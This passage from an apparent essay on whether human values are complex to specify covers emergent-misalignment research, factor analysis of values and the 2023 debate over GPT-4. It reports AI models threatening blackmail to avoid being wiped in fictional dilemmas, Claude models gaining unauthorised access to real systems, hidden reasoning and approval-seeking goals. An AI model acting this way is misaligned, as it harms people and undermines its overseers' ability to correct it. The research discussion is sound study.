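A commenter adds evidence that looks stronger. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write insecure code and found that it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment, and others have produced it by training models on bad medical or financial advice. Researchers can often strengthen or weaken it by changing the model's activations along one or a few directions. The commenter infers that models have a concept of general evil, that a tiny subspace underlies their understanding of morality, and that training a model to be good in some respects might also make it good in others.

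Researchers find only one such direction partly because their method can only produce one. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) takes 50 prompts, each with a misaligned and an aligned response, and averages the differences between their activations. That average is a single direction, however many ways there are to be misaligned. The paper warns that this direction may also encode the content or style of the responses. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) looks for several dimensions in a table of activations recorded on misaligned responses. Ten components hold 60–70% of the information, which the paper calls low-dimensional, although the remaining 30–40% lies outside them.

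*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides the most convincing case that a few directions matter. Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter model read the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Each row of the analysed table is the difference between two such readings. Nadaf kept four directions out of 5,120 for each of four topics, and the directions for different topics overlapped heavily.

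When Nadaf blocked these directions while training the model on bad advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, without training it on bad advice, raised the share to as much as 45.4%. Blocking them isn't yet a practical safeguard, because it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. Nadaf also tested only one model.

But Nadaf extracted the directions before the harmful training began. The model could already represent a reckless speaker, and the training used that ability. Four directions of 5,120 numbers each take up about 41 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, while the whole model takes up 28 gigabytes. These few directions control something the rest of the model had already learned.

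Researchers disagree about whether there is a general direction for evil. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared directions from models trained on different kinds of bad data. In one model, the directions for bad medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it misbehave more. Nadaf found that code shared the common subspace, but looked for it in an untrained model's response to descriptions of a speaker. Li and colleagues consider this a different phenomenon from emergent misalignment.

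*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a survey. Its rows are 104 fine-tuned models, and its columns are eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. Each row is a profile of how one model changed from the original. The usual single score for misalignment correlated strongly (0.84) with the overall size of the change, but left 40.5% of the variance in the profiles unexplained. Among pairs of models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible change. Because the profiles record only changes, they also leave out any information about deception that the original model already contained.

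### The elephant and the eight gigabytes

The reply about elephants responds to the commenter who raised emergent misalignment. According to it, a direction is useful only to a model that already has the concept, so the number of directions does not predict how many examples a mind needs to first learn about goodness. Zarncke wanted *k* to predict that number of examples.

The first commenter largely accepts that the direction works like a scale and that the model's actual conception of goodness must be in the weights that connect the direction to everything else. But the commenter argues that this conception cannot be enormous, since some models have only eight billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a decent approximation of goodness fits into eight gigabytes, along with everything else the model has learned.

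This is a better argument than counting directions because it addresses description length. If the approximation is good enough, it rules out the idea that values are too large for any computer to hold. But eight gigabytes is 64 billion bits, and a 3,000-character page of Python takes 24,000 bits, so the limit is about 2.7 million pages. Yudkowsky claimed that Frankena's list would not fit into one page. Even if only one parameter in 100,000 related to goodness, those parameters would fill about 27 pages unless they could be compressed. The commenter wants to measure what fraction of a model's weights deals with a given concept, which would be much more informative than the size of the whole model.

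It is also uncertain whether a model of this size has a good enough approximation of human values. The approximation may be accurate in ordinary cases but leave out something that matters in unusual ones, as in Yudkowsky's example of a specification that doesn't require anyone to be conscious.

The same commenter imagines a principal component analysis of possible actions and how good people consider them, and expects fewer than ten components to explain most of the variance. The result would depend on what the columns of the data table represent. If the only column is a goodness score for each action, there can be only one component, however hard it is to work out the scores. If each person has a column, the components describe how people's judgments agree and differ, and a long list of shared judgments again counts as one dimension.

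Another commenter asks whether ethics might be hard to distinguish from some version of decision theory, the study of rational choice. If so, explaining human values to an alien might take little more than that theory and a list of our tastes. Unlike a small number of directions, this would be a reason to expect human values to have a short description, but the commenter gives no evidence that ethics reduces to decision theory.

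Another reply argues that Zarncke's bottleneck limits the reward that trains a mind, but that the values the mind learns can have a much longer description, for the same reason that the genome does not limit their length. Like Yudkowsky, its author excludes shortcuts that need unrealistic amounts of computing power, such as deriving human values from the laws of physics. One comment, possibly by Zarncke, grants that each dimension's description length can be high but "not arbitrarily high", and cites Byrnes's few thousand lines of pseudocode, which again cover only innate drives.

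### An elbow at 150 comparisons

Zarncke also proposes an experiment. Researchers would collect choices between pairs of options that involve values, and test how well *N* choices predict further ones. If values have *k* dimensions, the predictions should stop improving much somewhere between *k* log *k* and *k*² choices. For *k* = 10, Zarncke expects this to happen at around 150 choices.

The formulas don't yield that number. With natural logarithms, 10 log 10 is about 23, and 10² is 100. Both formulas describe only how *N* grows with *k* and leave out a constant multiplier, so they can't give the elbow's exact location. Even if the multiplier were 1, an elbow at 150 would fit about 40 dimensions by the first formula and about 12 by the second.

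A more serious problem is that the elbow depends on the information the predictor starts with. In the invented population where a key of 1,000 coin tosses determines the shared answers, suppose each question reveals one person's rating of one statement. A predictor that has the key and the list of varying statements needs only one well-chosen answer to learn the person's trait, and then predicts every rating correctly. Its elbow is at 1, as it would be if all 1,000 entries in the key were +1. A predictor that starts with no information has to learn the coin-toss key one statement at a time, so it keeps improving at roughly the same rate until it has seen ratings of nearly all 1,000 statements.

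In practice, the predictor would almost certainly be a trained language model, because the task requires interpreting the questions. The model would already represent the features, and the elbow would show how many choices it takes to locate a person on them. Each choice provides at most one bit, so 150 choices provide at most 150 bits. If people follow a fixed preference only 80% of the time, as the repeated comparisons in the previous section suggested, the limit falls to about 42 bits. An elbow at 150 would be good evidence that the personal term in the chain rule is small for that set of questions, but it would not limit the size of the shared term.

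Experiments with reward models already give some idea of the result. On one of Luo and colleagues' benchmarks, accuracy levelled off after about 15 examples, although the mixture had 100 components. Eldagla and colleagues' personal terms never helped with new users, so they would give a flat curve, which on Zarncke's reading would mean that human values have no dimensions.

To measure how much information the features require, researchers would have to start with a learner that lacks them and count all the information it needs to predict people's choices. Such a learner would first have to learn to read the questions, and it would be hard to separate what it learned about values from everything else it learned.

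## What the complexity-of-value argument needs from psychology

Nobody has built a learner of that kind, so writers on alignment argue about the complexity of human values without a measurement of it. What they need from psychologists depends on how the argument runs. Yudkowsky does not set it out in numbered steps, but a fair reconstruction would be:

1. A very capable AI could pursue almost any goal, and knowing what people value would not by itself make it pursue that. *(Whether an AI acts on what it knows)*
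2. Specifying what people value takes a great many bits, and no short, practicable rule would do instead. *(Shared content)*
3. A specification with a small part missing can lose most of the value. *(Shared content)*
4. Where people's values differ, the specification has to settle whose values count or how to combine them. *(Differences between people)*
5. The AI gets no further data from humans once its builders have finished it. *(A condition, which says nothing about values)*
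6. So the builders have to get a long and nearly complete specification into the AI's preferences before they finish.

The fourth premise is an addition to Yudkowsky's argument. He writes as if there were one thing called value, and the argument works just as well that way. If all human beings were copies of one person, the other premises would still apply to the builders, but psychologists would find no factors, because factor analysis depends on differences between people.

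One of Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking that values take many bits to specify is that two values can go together in ordinary life even though neither can replace the other as a goal. An AI that wants only to make people happy may give them more freedom while it has little power, because freer people tend to be happier. With enough power, it would find something that works better, such as a huge number of brains set to maximum happiness, and would have no more use for freedom. The same applies to values that load on one factor. People who rate helpfulness highly also tend to rate honesty highly, but an AI that cared only about being helpful might tell many lies.

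### Humans compared with every possible goal

There is a good argument that survey factors have no bearing on how many bits it takes to specify human values. An AI's builders must pick one goal out of all the goals an AI could have, and hardly any of those resemble what a human wants. Survey factors describe only how people differ from one another, so they leave out what people's values have in common. Similarly, neighbours can tell their addresses apart by the house number, but a letter from abroad also needs the street, town and country.

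Surveys could still have produced evidence that values are complex. The average description length of people's values is at least their entropy, so if psychologists had found 200 independent yes-or-no value traits, each splitting the population evenly, describing a person's values would take at least 200 bits on average. Finding only a few factors, however, does not put an upper limit on the complexity of values.

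But this does not show that human values are complex, because shared content would drop out of the covariances even if it were only a wish for pleasure.

The counts in earlier sections are all upper limits, from 22 bits for a ranking of Schwartz's ten value types to 64 billion bits for a language model with eight billion parameters, so they do not rule out a shorter description of human values. Nobody can expect to prove a high minimum either, because by a theorem of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, a consistent set of axioms cannot prove that any particular string has a description length above a certain limit. The evidence for complexity therefore has to be indirect, and much of it consists of failed attempts at a short description. Besides Bentham's attempt with pleasure, Yudkowsky mentions Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal that everything people value comes down to getting better at compressing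 their sensory data.

Yudkowsky's more general argument, that most long strings have no short description, is weak evidence about values. It holds for strings picked at random, but scientists have often found a short rule behind a long list of facts. In 1600, someone could have used the same argument to claim that no simple law would ever replace the tables of planetary positions. Yudkowsky grants that nobody can settle the matter without a much more precise account of what makes something good.

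### How likely few factors are if values are complex

A defender of the disputed inference could make the more modest claim that a short list of factors is at least some evidence that human values are simple. If all human values came from five simple drives, each stronger in some people than in others, a survey would yield about five factors. If values had thousands of parts that each varied separately from person to person, a survey ought to yield many more.

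How much evidence it is depends on how often complex values would produce the same short list. By Bayes' rule,

*odds of simplicity afterwards = odds before × P(few factors | simple) / P(few factors | complex)*.

Someone might start at even odds that values are simple and think that simple values would produce few factors 95% of the time. Finding few factors would then raise the probability that values are simple from 50% to 76% if complex values would produce few factors 30% of the time, but only to 54% if they would do so 80% of the time.

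The 80% is a guess, but it seems much closer to the truth than the 30%. If Tooby and Cosmides are right, complicated inherited machinery is nearly the same in everyone and people differ mostly in degree, so most of the complexity doesn't show up in the covariances. Shared word meanings also make answers cluster. Researchers also partly choose the number of values, as when Schwartz and his colleagues divided one circle into ten values and later into 19.

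Simple values don't guarantee a short list of factors either. The invented population with 200 independent traits needed only a few dozen shared bits, yet it had 200 factors. Someone who thinks simple and complex values are each 80% likely to produce few factors has no reason to change their mind about whether values are simple when a study finds few.

The search that reduced 521 value descriptors to five factors is better evidence than a questionnaire with 56 items, because it gave additional factors more opportunity to appear. It counts against the idea that people differ strongly in hundreds of unrelated ways, but not against the idea that they share a large number of values.

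We might learn more from the variance that factors leave unexplained than from the number of factors. Suppose the factors explain 36% of the variance in one item, and retesting people a month later shows that 70% of the variance is stable. The 34% that is stable but unexplained then reflects lasting preferences that none of the factors captures. If most items had a remainder like this, describing a person's values would take far more numbers than one per factor.

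### Thirty fields that study values

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks psychology supports the view that human values are complex. He complains that alignment researchers borrow their picture of values from utility theory, which treats every preference as a quantity to weigh against the others, so that a taste for one flavour of jelly bean is the same kind of thing as a Muslim's refusal to eat pork. Miller lists 30 subfields of psychology that study different kinds of values, and describes several ways they differ. For example, people happily swap one film for another but may refuse to break a wedding vow for any amount of money. They also show off their political virtues to others, but rarely do so with a preference for aisle seats.

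Two people can give "respect for tradition" the same rating even though one would give up a tradition for a small benefit and the other would go to prison for it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to build an AI's goals from survey scores.

It is weaker evidence about description length. Miller himself imagines a sceptical reader objecting that academic fields split partly so that people can publish and get tenure. Sorting values into types can also make them shorter to describe. Suppose a person has 1,000 values, each with six properties, such as how readily the person would trade it away, and each property has four possible levels. Listing the properties value by value takes 12 bits per value, or 12,000 bits. If there are 30 types, and all values of one type have the same properties, describing the types takes 360 bits and giving the type of each value takes just under five bits per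 value, for a total of about 5,300 bits.

Miller wants AI systems to know the types because categories help with prediction. If they do, values have more structure than a flat list would suggest, though the description is still much longer than ten factor scores. He suspects that a powerful enough AI could in principle work out the whole architecture from books, films, purchases and votes, but he asks how anyone would check the result.

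### What is left to specify after a model has read human text

The condition that an AI gets no further data from humans doesn't restrict the data used to build it. Yudkowsky was thinking mainly of programmers who write down a goal by hand. Developers now train a language model on an enormous amount of human text before trying to give it a particular character, and that text contains much of what people know about loyalty, honesty and excusable lies.

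Write *V* for a good enough specification of human values and *M* for the trained model. The chain rule gives

*K(V) ≤ K(M) + K(V | M) + a small term*.

The complexity-of-value thesis is about *K(V)*, which training a model does not change. The developers still have to supply *K(V | M)*, which could be tiny. A 100-character English sentence, perhaps asking the model to do what thoughtful people would approve of, takes at most 800 bits.

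The thesis can be true and still matter less than it used to. Yudkowsky compared specifying worthwhile happiness to writing a rule by hand that recognises cats in pictures, which he considered impossible. Programs now recognise cats very well, and building them didn't require a short definition of a cat.

The 800 bits are enough only if the model's idea of what thoughtful people approve of is accurate, including in situations nobody has written about. If a small omission can ruin the result, the model's idea may not be good enough even if it is right in nearly every ordinary case.

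### Whose values to follow

Once a model supplies the content that people's values share, differences between people make up more of what is left to specify, and survey factors become useful for describing them. Ten factor scores describe a person in about 100 bits. If the scores are normally distributed, ten averages and 55 variances and covariances describe their distribution within a country. At 16 bits per number, that takes 1,040 bits per country, or 26 kilobytes for 200 countries. An AI with this information would be less likely to mistake its developers' priorities for everybody's.

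It would still miss disagreements that the scores do not record. People in Turkey, for example, disagreed about gender equality with other Europeans who valued equality just as much.

A short description of a disagreement also doesn't resolve it. Suppose that 60 villagers would mildly prefer to drain a pond and 40 consider it sacred. That sentence describes the dispute almost completely. A majority vote would drain the pond, but a rule that weighs how strongly people feel might keep it. The villagers may also disagree about the rule, and nobody can calculate the right one from a covariance matrix. Having few factors makes it easier to state the problem of whose values to follow, but the disputed inference was about how hard it is to specify values at all.

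### The 2023 argument about GPT-4

The idea that a language model might supply the specification led to a long dispute with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation associated with Yudkowsky. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that MIRI's writers had expected it to be difficult both to specify a function that measures how good any outcome is and, separately, to make an AI care about that function. Because GPT-4, then a leading model, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant, Barnett concluded that specifying the function was easier than MIRI had suggested.

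As evidence that MIRI had expected trouble here, Barnett quotes Nate Soares, one of its researchers, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares said the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse told it to fill a cauldron, was a fairly realistic depiction of AI. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He thinks the complexity of value shows that an AI has to learn values instead of having them written in by hand, but gives little indication of how hard alignment is.

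In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgments. He distinguished what an AI can predict from what it prefers, and thought only shaping its preferences was hard in theory. That process is already unreliable, and he argued that the complexity of human values makes it more dangerous than if the AI's preferences had to contain only a single bit. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, thought the main problem was aiming a superintelligent AI at any specific goal at all. Soares thought that pointing an AI at human judgment indirectly was probably the right answer to the difficulty of describing goodness, but that most of the alignment problem lay elsewhere.

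One commenter summarized Barnett's point as saying that it now takes few bits to point to human values, because a short piece of code can ask GPT what is good. Barnett accepted the summary. Another commenter objected that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers is just as short. The comparison is a little unfair, since a language model can be part of the AI's own reasoning and a stranger on the phone can't. But both programs only return an answer, and something else has to make the AI act on it.

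The most useful correction came from a commenter who pointed out that a short description is not enough if bad goals have short descriptions too. Suppose that training favours goals that are short to describe given what the model knows, so that every extra bit halves a goal's chances. If "what people value" takes 300 bits and "what the raters approve of" takes 290, training is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely to produce an AI that seeks approval. If the model knew more, the figures might fall to 100 and 90 bits, but the ratio would still be 1,024. Real training follows such a rule loosely at best. Still, Yudkowsky raised a similar worry when he advised being suspicious of an AI that produces correct moral answers with no apparent source, because it may have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it.

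A year later, Barnett stood by the argument but regretted some careless wording. He restated it as a claim about behaviour, saying that people had feared an AI would rigidly follow the letter of a flawed goal and that language models usually don't.

Another participant suggested in 2023 that language models could make AI safer by writing out their reasoning in text that people can read. That now looks less dependable, because Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

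In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub, considered most current language models pretty well aligned. He would probably have chosen what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a median human would want after the same process. He was still very worried about future systems.

### Advice that a model gives but does not follow

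The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) separate what a model knows from what it does more clearly than the debate about GPT-4 could. They put Claude models into fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI about to be wiped discovers that the man responsible is having an affair. Models that threaten to expose him often write that this could count as blackmail, then argue that their assigned goal matters more.

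The version of Claude that the researchers started from misbehaved 22% of the time across three kinds of dilemma. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resists very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%.

A quite different set of examples, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, did equally well with 1/28 as much text. Claude Sonnet 4, the model whose behaviour the researchers were trying to improve, drafted the users' questions and answered them. It was then given the relevant section of Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and rewrote its answers. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

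The model could therefore write the advice before it could be relied on to follow it. A short program could generate similar text from the model, the constitution and the researchers' instructions, so the training examples added little information, as measured by description length. For these dilemmas *K(V | M)* was evidently small, but the model still needed training to act on the advice.

However, among models trained on documents about the constitution, those that remembered it better also did better on the blackmail test. But the models gave different answers depending on whether Kutasov and colleagues asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, and so did the later Claude Opus 4.5.

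The experiments also bear on whether values have a simple core. Yudkowsky thinks reasoning about facts has one, roughly a preference for simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, and that this is why minds that evolved to find fruit could discover general relativity. He sees no such core in goodness, so an AI that behaves well on familiar problems may fail on an unfamiliar one. Training on near copies of the test improved the test scores but not the results of broader audits, much as he would expect.

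The success of the advice examples fits Yudkowsky's view less well, because learning to advise users changed what the model did when it was acting for itself. Values may have more of a core than he believes. Or the model may have already learned from human text what a conscientious character is like, so the training only had to select that character. In that case, the core can be described briefly only to a reader who already knows a great deal about people.

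Documents used earlier in training can also change what a model learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how the models should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed.

The evidence is more encouraging for problems that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But a benchmark can detect all ten of these failures,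 and Lindsey writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to look inside its models to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

Models have also failed outside fictional dilemmas. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic attributes these incidents, and another during British government testing, partly to its own security procedures. It also blames two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, neither of which sounds like ignorance of what people value.
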